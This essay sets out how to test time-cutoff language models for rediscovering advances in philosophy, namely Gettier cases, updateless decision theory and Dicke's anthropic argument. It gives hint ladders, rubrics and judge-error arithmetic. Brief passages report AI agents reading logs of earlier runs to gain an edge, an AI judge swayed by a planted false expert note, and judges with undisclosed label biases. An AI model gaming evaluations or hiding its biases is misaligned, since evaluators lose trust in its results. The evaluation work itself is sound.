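Testers can estimate *p* and *q* by counting successes, even though nobody can list every direction a philosopher might take. Suppose a model found Gettier's argument in 1 of 1,000 answers when told only the topic, and in 250 of 1,000 when the prompt also mentioned the definition. Mentioning the definition was then worth log₂ 250, or about 8 bits, to that model. Another model might gain more or less from the same words. If a model never succeeds without the hint, testers can estimate only a lower bound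 on the hint's value.

The fraction of a solution that a prompt reveals seems to be a poor substitute for this measure. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models parts of worked solutions, including solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy climbed steadily as they revealed more words at random, but when they revealed the solution from the beginning, accuracy barely moved until most of it was visible. Similarly, the opening of Gettier's paper, where he sets out other philosophers' definitions, would help a model much less than a few sentences about the coins.

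A tester can also help after the model has answered. Picking the best of 1,024 answers contributes up to 10 bits of information, as much as telling the model at the start which of 1,024 directions to take.

### Why many attempts mislead

Testers have a good reason to collect many answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and for many problems the correct answer turned up only occasionally. Collecting many answers does no harm if a reliable checker grades them. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses two independent programs to check formal proofs of recently solved problems, so an agent can't pass through luck or persuasive writing. Without access to outside sources, the best of seven AI agents solved 7 of 40 problems.

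In philosophy, the judge will sometimes accept an answer that doesn't contain the target. Suppose this happens with 2% of empty answers, and that the model has no idea of Gettier's argument. The judge correctly rejects any one answer with probability 0.98. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the probability of rejecting all 100 answers is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The probability of at least one false success is therefore

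1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The chance of at least one false success is 18% with 10 answers and more than 50% with 35. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a judge who is fooled by a certain phrase once will probably be fooled by it again. The chance would then be lower than these figures for a model that never uses the phrase and higher for one that uses it often.

Drawing still more answers doesn't help, because, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out, it leaves the judge's rate of false acceptances unchanged. Suppose a model finds Gettier's argument once in 1,000 answers, and the judge always recognises it but also accepts about 2% of the answers that lack it. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge would accept 100 that contain the argument and about 2,000 that don't, so fewer than 5% of the accepted answers would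 contain it.

Stroebl and colleagues studied this in programming, where a short set of tests accepts some programs that a longer set rejects. Weaker models produced these false successes more often. When the team penalized each false success, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. Vintage models are weak by current standards, so philosophy testers should probably expect the same problem.

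### Guarding against false successes

Testers should fix the rubric and the number of attempts before they see any answers, because these choices can decide whether a model gets credit. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA built virtual worlds with hidden laws and asked AI systems to discover them. ARIA reports the best of three runs for each world and doesn't penalise wrong laws. This is reasonable for exploring what the systems can do, but under the same rule in philosophy, a model could list forty objections to the definition of knowledge and get full credit if one was Gettier's. ARIA also found that agents sometimes read the logs of earlier runs, so testers have to isolate each attempt from the others.

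A stricter rule gives credit only for the answer the model ranks first. The judge then scores one answer instead of 100, and the chance of a false success falls back to 2%. The model may lose credit for a good idea it ranked sixtieth, but that seems fair, because philosophical competence includes telling which of your ideas are good. Testers could separately report whether the target appeared anywhere in the 100 answers, as Levine and colleagues did for Python programs, provided they also state the judge's error rate.

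To check whether the model objects to everything, testers could include decoy prompts that ask it to find the flaw in a sound argument, such as Condorcet's demonstration that majority voting can produce cycles. If the model attacks that argument as confidently as it attacks the definition of knowledge, its objection to the definition is weak evidence of insight.

Testers can check the judge by mixing empty answers with real ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* calls the share of empty answers that the judge accepts the null acceptance rate. In its example from physics, a simplified model of a physical system is tested on whether it can predict its own future states. A "model" that replaces every state with zero passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because it only had to predict that zero stays zero. The philosophical equivalent might be an undeniable remark such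 as "knowledge may require more than we suppose." The judge also needs to be given some genuine answers in unfamiliar wording, because a judge who rejected everything would have a perfect null acceptance rate of zero.

The empty answers must be hard to reject. In one of that paper's experiments, the test rejected all of the first empty candidates. The team decided these were too weak and tried stronger ones, some of which passed. For Gettier, a good empty answer might be a story about someone who guesses correctly for no reason, or someone with excellent evidence for a false belief. Both resemble his case, but neither is a counterexample to the definition.

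If a judge rejects 150 decoys in a row, testers can be about 95% confident that the null acceptance rate is below 2%. The rate would have to be about 0.05% to keep the chance of a false success in 100 attempts below 5%, and confirming that would take about 6,000 decoys. Allowing fewer attempts would take much less work than judging 6,000 decoys.

### Producing, recognising and predicting

Testers can ask a model to produce the idea, ask it to pick the idea out from rivals, or measure the probability it assigns to the original text. Only the first method fully tests rediscovery, but small models may always fail it, and the other two can still give some information about those models.

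In a recognition test, the model might see four short arguments about knowledge, matched for length and style, and choose the strongest. A guess would be right a quarter of the time, and the model has to supply at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Testers would therefore need to ask many such questions, vary the order of the options, and ask the model for its reasons. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* describes a test of AI models on visual puzzles. When the models solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A model could similarly choose Gettier's argument because it sounds the most sceptical. Recognition is still worth measuring, since a model that reliably picked out good arguments would be useful even if people had to come up with the arguments.

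Surprisal requires no judge. For a text made up of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it is

*S* = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁),

which adds up how improbable the model found each token given the ones before it.

Most of those bits have little to do with the idea. A 2,000-byte passage at 1.2 bits per byte has a surprisal of 2,400 bits, nearly all from names, word choice and punctuation. The conclusion that Smith lacks knowledge may depend on a single "not", which accounts for a few bits. Gettier wrote plain English in the manner of other analytic philosophers of the time, so a 1962 model might assign his paper a low surprisal without having anticipated the argument. It might assign an equally low surprisal to a bad paper in the same style. Spelling also affects the score. *Lüshi-1840* converted its test histories to the character forms and punctuation of the training text, because mismatches penalised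 the models trained on that text unevenly from passage to passage.

A high value can also mislead, because Gettier's argument can be stated in many ways. A model could assign a high probability to the argument but a low probability to his particular wording.

Testers can reduce these problems by scoring only the words that carry the idea and comparing them with a rival ending. Luo and colleagues did the first of these in their tests on historical events, giving the model an opening phrase and scoring only the event and its year. A philosophy tester could supply Gettier's story and compare the surprisal of "Smith does not know" with that of "Smith knows". A difference of 3 bits would mean that the model assigns one ending 2³ = 8 times the probability of the other. But because the prompt would contain Gettier's case, this would measure the model's verdict on the case rather than its ability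 to invent it.

### Equivalent answers and generous readers

A judge can't expect the model to use Gettier's words. *Discovery Foundation Models* suggests that, in science, two representations needn't match symbol for symbol if they support the same operations. By analogy, a philosophical answer should count if it raises the same objection to the same view. A story about a forged banknote matches Gettier's if someone in it has a well-supported belief that is true only by luck, and the model concludes that the definition of knowledge fails.

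A good answer may also be entirely different from the withheld advance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring, which compares each answer with the original paper, may overlook a different method that works as well or better. Testers could report such answers in a separate category rather than counting them as failures.

Judges can be too generous as well as too strict. Suppose a vintage model writes, "True opinion, however well supported, is not yet knowledge." A modern reader may see Gettier's point in this, but a philosopher in 1930 could have meant only that knowledge requires certainty. Judges should have to quote the words that satisfy each rubric item and give no credit for steps they filled in themselves.

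A fixed follow-up question can settle some of these doubts. Testers could describe two people with equally good but inconclusive evidence, one of whom is right only by luck, and ask whether each has knowledge. An answer based on Gettier's point should distinguish between them. If the model denies knowledge to both, it is probably just treating certainty as a requirement for knowledge. Because the question is itself a hint, the reply should not raise the model's original score.

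### AI and human judges

An AI judge can read thousands of answers cheaply, but any judge good enough for the job has been trained on discussions of Gettier. It may therefore fill in the missing parts of a half-stated argument, as a human expert might. Its knowledge can also override the rubric. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that AI judges given reference answers that conflicted with their training often relied on their training instead. They scored almost normally when the replacement reference agreed with their training, so they were evidently able to follow the instructions. That study used questions with known answers, but the same thing could happen if a philosophy rubric required something slightly different from the textbook version of an argument. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) also reports that reference answers and background information help AI judges but also bias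 them.

Judges also shouldn't know who wrote an answer, or when. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges preferred answers labelled 2025 to answers labelled 1950. They also favoured answers attributed to experts most, then those attributed to people in general, then those attributed to AI. They rarely mentioned the labels in their written explanations. The judges included GPT-4o and Gemma 3, and newer models may be less biased.

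Even with the labels removed, graders could recognize a vintage model's answers by their old-fashioned prose. Testers could ask a modern AI to rewrite everything in one style, but it might supply missing steps of the argument. It is safer to mix in real passages from the period that don't contain the target, so that old-fashioned prose no longer shows which answers came from the model.

Judges should work separately too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge checked a database itself and confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly. It still failed the work after a false note from a supposed expert, scoring it 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the note.

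Li and colleagues used a panel of AI judges, excluding the models whose answers were being scored, and compared the panel's scores with one human's on ten answers. The average gap was 0.625 points on a ten-point scale, but it was a full point on the five answers that the human rated lower, all of which the human had given the same score. Ten answers and one human rater are too few to show that a panel is reliable.

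Philosophers know Gettier's argument too, and they may agree with each other no better than the machine-learning researchers who compared solutions for Mishra and colleagues. A sensible compromise would be to have an AI judge discard the clearly empty answers and two philosophers independently score the rest, along with a random sample of the discarded ones. An answer would count as a success only if both philosophers accepted it. If each wrongly accepts 2% of empty answers and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 0.04% of them, and the chance of a false success in 100 attempts falls from 87% to about 4%. In practice it would be higher, because two people with the same training are likely to misread the same vague sentence.

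### Comparison groups

The modern twin should get the same prompts as the vintage model, and the judges should score both sets of answers together. The twin's answers show whether a model of that size can set out the argument at all at each rung. They also test the rubric, because they show what a correct argument looks like when written by a model of that size.

Testing models of several sizes with hints shows whether ability is growing, even when none of them succeeds without help. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a series of models on school mathematics. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. When shown half the words of a solution, models trained with about a thousandth as many operations scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at every level of help.

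The team then used small models' scores with hints to forecast how a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation would score without hints. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while the usual method's forecast was 13 points too low. Philosophy testers could try the same method to estimate how large a vintage model would have to be to find Gettier's argument from the topic alone. Their forecast would be much less reliable, because these mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, and because one more sentence of Gettier's story can reveal nearly the whole argument at once.

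Finally, testers need to compare the model with people who have not met the idea. If a third of first-year students invent a case like Gettier's when asked whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge, a model that does the same has shown roughly the ability of a good first-year student. The students should get the same prompts and number of attempts as the model, and the judges should not know which answers are theirs. Professional philosophers would be a better comparison, but nearly all of them have read Gettier. To use them, testers would need a more obscure idea and would have to ask each participant afterwards whether they had come across it before.

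## What would a test in decision theory look like?

Updateless choice, a 2009 proposal in decision theory, is roughly the idea that you should sometimes keep to the plan that looked best before you learned something, even when you now know that the plan will only cost you money. Most philosophers outside decision theory probably don't know the idea, so it may be possible to test them on it as well as models. Much of the argument for updateless choice is arithmetic, so judges should have less to disagree about than with Gettier.

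A test could also target two older advances that updateless choice grew out of, Newcomb's problem and the split between causal and evidential decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor with an excellent record puts two boxes in front of you, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

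Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. Your average winnings are then:

- **Opaque box only:** 1,000,000*p*
- **Both boxes:** 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

Taking one box does better when 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, so the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't use *p*. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one option is better than the other in every state of the world. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a version by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a psychologist either deposited a million dollars in your bank account last Friday or didn't,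 depending on a prediction. The psychologist now offers you a $1,000 bill, and refusing it can't change whether the million was deposited.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists turned these two lines of reasoning into two theories. Both say to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, covers both with one formula:

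EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) · *u*(*w*)

Here *a* is an act, *w* is a way the world might be, and *u*(*w*) is how much the agent values *w*. The theories differ over cr(*w* : *a*). Evidential decision theory takes it to be the probability of *w* given that the agent does *a*, while causal decision theory takes it to be the probability that *w* would come about if the agent did *a*.

Your choice can't affect what is in the boxes. If you think the opaque box is full with probability *q*, the causal formula gives 1,000,000*q* for taking it alone and 1,000,000*q* + 1,000 for taking both. Causal theorists therefore take both boxes, whereas evidential theorists take one.

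Evidential theorists have more trouble with the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Giving up smoking would be evidence that you don't have the lesion, but it wouldn't remove the lesion if you had it. A causal theorist who enjoys smoking therefore keeps smoking. Someone who follows a simple version of evidential theory quits, losing the pleasure for no health benefit, although some defenders argue that a more careful version avoids this.

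### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, described a case where causal and evidential decision theorists make the same choice and may both be wrong. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game before, you will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

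Both kinds of theorist refuse. Paying causes only a loss, and you already know the coin came up tails, so your paying can't be evidence that you will get $10,000. But the sums look different from before the toss. Someone who would pay can expect, on average,

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

while someone who would refuse gets nothing either way. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *updateless decision theory* points out that both kinds of theorist would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them beforehand, but refuse once Omega asks for the money.

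A player who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that fined them $1,000 for refusing to pay. Nesov rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the toss, so only the player's own reasoning can lead them to pay.

Dai, whose concern with AI's philosophical competence came partly from puzzles like this, proposed a solution that August. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent that doesn't explicitly update its probabilities. An ordinary agent sets the probability of heads to zero when it sees tails, but Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities and chooses the response to tails that would have the best results overall, counting the case where the coin came up heads. Dai writes the example as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with either nothing or $10,100, for an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always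 ends with $100. The difference is again $4,950.

This agent still uses evidence. In effect, it chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe, and a good policy often responds to what the agent sees. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls and says how likely the next one is to be red. Its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so it says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after drawing a red ball. An ordinary agent that updates would say the same. In the coin case the two agents act differently, because what the agent would do on tails affects what it gets on heads.

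Yudkowsky and Soares later developed a related theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can forecast the agent's choice by computing the same function, so the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the genetic lesion doesn't depend on the function's output, so the agent smokes.

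### Three possible targets

| Target | Cutoff | What the model must do | What is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 1969 | End of 1968 | Invent a case in which dominance and expected utility conflict | That the problem matters, but not its answer |
| Causal and evidential theory, 1970s | End of 1971 | Define two kinds of expected utility and find a case that separates them | The distinction, but not which theory is right |
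| Updateless choice, 2009 | End of 2008 | Argue for acting on the best policy as judged before the evidence | The arithmetic, but not the principle |

A model with a 1968 cutoff could draw on Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, which already calculated expected utility in the evidential way. It would also have read about predestination, where people who behave well because good behaviour is a sign that God has already saved them reason like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A rubric would therefore need to require the model to state an explicit conflict between two principles of choice.

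The separation of the two theories is harder to date. Robert Stalnaker suggested a causal formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a full account in 1978. A 1971 cutoff excludes both but keeps Nozick's paper, which already discusses whether dominance arguments can be relied on when an act has no causal influence on the state of the world. The model would only have to turn that discussion into two definitions. Both early cutoffs also fall in the period when training text is hardest to get, so updateless choice is the most practical of the three to test.

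### What earlier philosophers left to discover

Philosophers had suggested sticking to good plans long before 2009. In 1986 David Gauthier proposed, roughly, that you should carry out a plan now if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Greene objects that this doesn't say which earlier time counts. The time matters in Newcomb's problem, where the best plan before the prediction is to take one box and the best plan after it is to take both.

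Edward McClennen's 1990 theory requires the agent to have actually made a commitment beforehand. A "resolute" agent notices a good plan, resolves to follow it and later acts on that resolution. Someone who had no warning of the game has made no such resolution, so McClennen's agent would keep the $100. Gauthier's later view, from 1993, leads to the same choice. On that view, you should follow a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it, and paying after tails leaves you $100 worse off.

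Two steps remained. Someone had to judge plans from the agent's starting beliefs, before any evidence came in, and drop the requirement that the agent had actually committed to anything. Meacham took both in a draft dated 20 May 2009, two months after Nesov's post and almost three months before Dai's. Meacham's agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. The formula resembles the earlier one, but it scores complete strategies (*CS*) using the agent's initial probabilities (*ic*) and initial utilities (*iu*):

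CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) · *iu*(*w*)

The draft doesn't cite Nesov or LessWrong. Meacham was replying to a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne about agents who do badly because they can't bind themselves. This is encouraging for the test, because it suggests that a reader of the academic literature up to 2008 had enough to reach the idea. It also suggests that the final step wasn't enormous, and Meacham says that other rules with similar features are easy to find.

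### A design for updateless choice

**Training text.** Developers would train a model on books, journals and web pages from before 2009, a cutoff less than three months before Nesov's post. They should use copies of web pages archived at the time, because current versions can include text added since. The current page for *Counterfactual Mugging* links to posts from as late as 2025, and LessWrong's copies of earlier posts may also have picked up later material.

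The cutoff alone would not remove the answer. Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists a 2006 mailing-list email that Dai later called a "proto-UDT" (UDT is updateless decision theory), and a May 2007 blog post in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported the ideas of Joshua von Korff, a physics student. In one of von Korff's examples, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives the traveller a gold coin only if the traveller would have given a beggar a penny. Von Korff's rule is to choose the plan for all your decisions that maximises expected utility now, and then stick to it, which means giving the beggar the penny.

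This is counterfactual mugging, described almost two years before it got that name. Developers would have to remove both documents by hand, along with any copies or discussion of them. A keyword search could still miss a retelling of the story about the beggar. As a check, testers could give the same prompts to a model with a 2005 cutoff. The ChronoGPT series includes models with 2005 and 2008 cutoffs, although they are small and would probably fail both tests.

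The name "Omega" would not be a sign of leakage, because it already appears in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky that belongs in the training data.

**Prompts.** The ladder of hints described earlier fits this target with a few changes.

| Rung | Prompt |
|---|---|
| 1. Open invitation | "Choose a principle that most decision theorists accept and explain what, if anything, is wrong with it." |
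| 2. Topic | "How should a rational agent use what it has learned when deciding what to do?" |
| 3. Puzzle case | Nesov's story without his calculation, then "What should you do, and why?" |
| 4. Case and standard verdict | The same story, with the claim that you should refuse because the coin has already landed |
| 5. Choice of answers | The same story, with three options: refuse; pay only if you had promised to; or pay because that was the best rule before the toss |

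Gettier's puzzle case revealed most of his advance. The puzzle case here reveals Nesov's contribution but not Dai's or Meacham's, since a reader still has to find a principle that explains why anyone should pay. Testers could count success on the first two rungs as full rediscovery and report success on the third separately, as solving a problem that someone else had posed. The prompts should avoid words such as "policy" and "commit", which would hint at the answer.

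Testers also need a decoy, such as a version of the story in which Omega would have paid $10,000 on heads whether or not the person would have paid on tails. A policy of paying then loses $50 on average compared with refusing. If a model still pays, its answer probably reflects only generosity or obedience.

**Rubric.** A full pass requires all four of these steps, in any words.

1. The answer gives a case in which an act looks bad once the agent has its evidence, and recognises that the act will bring the agent no benefit from then on.
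2. It compares the possible policies from before the evidence arrived, and shows that the best one includes that act.
3. It states a general principle, that an agent should do what the best policy prescribes as judged from its starting beliefs.
4. It explains that the principle applies even if the agent never made a commitment and had no warning.

On the third rung, the prompt supplies the case, so the model only has to recognise why paying looks bad. No step requires the model to say that it would pay.

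**Sample answers.** An invented answer to the third prompt that should pass might read:

> "Paying the $100 will gain me nothing, because the coin has landed. But before the toss, a rule of paying on tails was worth $4,950 on average, and a rule of refusing was worth nothing. I made no promise and had no chance to make one, but that shouldn't matter. I should follow the best rule in any situation, judging the rules by what I believed before I knew which situation I was in."

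An answer that falls just short of the advance might read, "Had I known about the offer, I would have signed a contract to pay. Nobody told me, so it is too late, and I will keep my money." This answer recognises the loss and, if it includes the calculation, compares the policies, but it goes no further than McClennen did. Causal and evidential theorists can already agree that binding yourself in advance would be a good idea, so recognising this is not enough to count as the advance.

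A false pass might read, "I would pay. Omega is never wrong, and someone so honest will surely reward me later." The model reaches the verdict Dai favours by ignoring the stipulation that you will never meet Omega again. The comments under Nesov's post contain similar material for testing the judges. One commenter compares paying Omega to repaying a neighbour who bought a losing lottery ticket on your behalf. Another points out that you have a long-term relationship with the neighbour and none with Omega.

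Other comments would be harder to score. One person argues that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you have to do it when the situation arises. This is close to both the third step and Gauthier's 1986 view, so judges should give credit for the third step only if the answer makes clear that the agent evaluates the policy from the standpoint it had before it got the evidence.

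Testers could use another objection from the comments as a fixed follow-up question. Suppose you might instead meet a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting the second predictor is *r*, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − *r*) on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*r*. Paying is better only when *r* is below about 33%. A model that understood its earlier answer should see that the best policy depends on which predictors it is likely to meet, and one that had only learned to say "pay" probably wouldn't.

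### Why score the argument rather than the verdict?

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 respondents who gave an answer, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one box and 39% towards taking two. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, the figures were 21% and 73%. Most of these specialists would therefore lose points under a rubric that rewarded taking one box.

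Functional decision theory is more controversial still. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz criticises it using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. You can see the million dollars, and taking both boxes guarantees you $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the $1,000, because people who do so usually find a full box. Schwarz accepts that these people end up richer but denies that this makes their choice rational. Greene reports that Arntzenius called people who would leave the $1,000 "insane".

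*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* questions the theory's assumption that it is rational to act on whatever dispositions you would wish to have. You might benefit from being disposed to do something even if it isn't rational to do it when the time comes. Greene raises a narrower problem for cases where the predictor acted before the agent was born, so the agent's way of deciding can't have caused the prediction. Greene otherwise wants to judge decision theories by their results, but thinks that such a case tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality.

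The theory also has a gap, which Dai acknowledged from the start. The agent has to estimate how its choice is logically related to other computations, such as Omega's prediction, and nobody had a general account of how to do that. *Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that makes these estimates.

Most of these objections concern whether the principle is true, and a model can state the principle clearly while doubting it. Suppose a model completes all four steps and then says it would keep the $100, because a good policy can require irrational acts. That model should pass, and has arguably done better than one that never noticed the objection. We can learn very little from the verdict alone, since a model that chose at random would pay half the time.

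The benchmark DTBench already separates skill from opinion. According to the research group Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions about decision theory with objectively correct answers, and another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Epoch AI leaves the attitude questions out of its accuracy score.

### Why current models can't take the test

Current models were trained on the answer, and their vocabulary sometimes shows it. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that all nine models tested said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. The question didn't name the predictor, but GPT-4o and a Qwen model called it Omega, the name used in Yudkowsky's post and on LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of the rationalist community around LessWrong, 63% favoured one box and 7% favoured two, so the models agree with the forum much more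 than with academic philosophers. The models may still have reached their answer by reasoning.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) reports a similar test of seven newer models, which also all took one box. The experimenter then cut the million dollars to $1,001. By the same calculation as before, taking one box is now better on average only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Grok both assumed an accuracy of 99% and calculated about $991 for one box and $1,010 for two. DeepSeek switched to two boxes, but Grok still took one, so it seems to have been repeating a familiar answer rather than reasoning evidentially. Claude also still took one box, but its choice was consistent with its reasoning, because it treated the predictor as reliable enough that the choice was between $1,001 and $1,000.

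A model's view can also change without exposure to any new argument. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes training the model Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. In one game, two stallholders each choose whether to hold their prices or cut them. Each gains one point if both hold and nothing if both cut. If only one cuts, that one gains two points and the other loses one.

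Kimi made a group of attempts at each game. The researchers scored each attempt by how well its choice did on average against the others in the group, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Slashing scores higher than holding whatever the others do, so training favoured attempts that slashed, along with the causal reasoning that often led to them. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and two moved the other way.

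The training rewarded choices in games, not good arguments about decision theory, so the new opinion isn't evidence of better philosophy. The developers of a vintage model should keep games like these out of its later training, because the games could push it towards refusing Omega before the test begins.

When asked which decision theory is correct, two other models in the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers. They are very unlikely to have come up with the name themselves, so at least part of the answer came from text written in 2017 or later.

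## What would a test in anthropic reasoning look like?

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist, or that you find yourself at a particular place and time. For example, someone might ask why Earth has seas when so many planets are dry. Part of the answer is that nobody could live on a dry planet to ask, so Earth is not a randomly chosen planet.

A test could include Robert Dicke's explanation of a coincidence between two enormous numbers, which is best known from a 1961 paper and which most physicists accept. It could pair this with targets that philosophers still dispute, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem and the doomsday argument. Both concern what you should believe when you don't know your place in time or in a population.

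### Dirac's coincidence and Dicke's reply

The electric attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational attraction between them. The physicist Paul Dirac (1937), in *The Cosmological Constants*, thought that numbers this large needed "some entirely different type of explanation". Dirac also noticed that the age of the universe is a similar number if you measure it in a natural atomic unit, roughly the time light takes to cross an electron. Peebles (2016), in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957–1967*, writes the coincidence as

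*e*²/(*G m*ₚ *m*ₑ) ~ *t m*ₑ *c*³/*e*² ~ 10⁴⁰.

The left side is the ratio of the two forces, and the middle is the age of the universe, *t*, in atomic units. *G* is the strength of gravity, *e* the charge of the particles, *m*ₚ and *m*ₑ their masses, and *c* the speed of light.

Dirac guessed that the two numbers are always about equal. The age of the universe, *t*, keeps growing, so the ratio of the forces would have to grow with it. If charges, masses and the speed of light stay fixed, *G* must shrink in proportion to 1/*t*, so gravity would be half as strong when the universe was twice as old.

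Dicke's reply was that Dirac had treated the present as a random moment in cosmic history. The argument, as Kragh (2010) sets it out in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, goes roughly like this:

1. Physicists need carbon and other elements heavier than helium, or there would be no physicists.
2. Stars make these elements and scatter them into space, so nobody can exist until the universe is about as old as a star's lifetime.
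3. Long after that, most stars will have burned out, and there will be few warm planets to live on.
4. Anyone who measures the age of the universe will therefore find that it is roughly the lifetime of a typical star.
5. That lifetime is about (ħ/*Mc*²) × (ħ*c*/*GM*²), where *M* is the mass of a proton and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The first factor is a unit of atomic time, and the second measures how weak gravity is.
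6. In that unit, the age should come out close to the number that measures gravity's weakness, even if gravity never changes.

The two numbers are only loosely close. By Dicke's figures, the number for gravity is about 2 × 10³⁸ and the age is about 10⁴², so they differ by a factor of several thousand. Physicists still thought the match needed explaining, because nothing obvious stops two such numbers from being much further apart. Dicke explained only why anyone who measures the universe's age will find it near the number for gravity, not why the universe has lasted as long as it has.

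Brandon Carter made this a general principle in a 1973 lecture, published the following year as *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*. The principle is that observers should expect to see only what is compatible with the conditions they need to exist. Carter's weak version applies this to our location in space and time, as Dicke had. The strong version holds that the universe and its basic constants must allow observers to arise at some stage. Carter thought that a prediction from the weak version could be a complete physical explanation, but that one from the strong version could not, unless perhaps there are many universes with different constants.

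Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to “Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology”*, calls the principle one of the most controversial proposals in cosmology. Most of the controversy concerns the strong version, so testers should ask only for the weak one. Even the weak version did not persuade Dirac, who replied to Dicke that no argument was decisive either way and that he preferred the assumption that "allows the possibility of endless life". The evidence has since gone against Dirac. Peebles reports that precise tracking of the Moon now tightly limits any weakening of gravity.

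### What would a model with a 1960 cutoff already know?

Dicke's 1961 paper is only the best-known version of the argument, so a tester who used its date as the training cutoff would leave the target advance in the training data, and the model would probably know the answer. Kragh found that Dicke had published the argument by 1957, remarking in papers on other subjects that the age of the universe now "is not random but conditioned by biological factors". In 1958 Dicke added the estimate from the lifetimes of stars.

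A cutoff at the end of 1956 would be safer and would leave nearly everything the model needs. Dirac had published his numbers almost twenty years earlier, and Hermann Bondi's 1952 textbook *Cosmology* discussed them. Physicists knew how stars burn hydrogen, and Fred Hoyle had argued that stars also make the heavier elements, though the fullest account did not appear until late 1957.

In a talk early in 1957, just before the answer appeared, Dicke listed three explanations of the large numbers (reissued in *The Experimental Basis of Einstein's Theory*, 2011). He supposed that most physicists thought they were an accident. Arthur Eddington had tried to derive them with elaborate mathematics, and Dirac took them as a sign of some connection that nobody yet understood. Dicke preferred Dirac's view and did not mention observers. So a physicist who knew all the relevant facts and had thought hard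 about the problem could still miss the argument.

Carter's history suggests the same. In 1967, as a doctoral student, he wrote a long manuscript whose stated purpose was to clarify this coincidence. He never reached that topic in the manuscript, which according to Kragh does not connect such coincidences with observers. He learned of Dicke's work only the following year.

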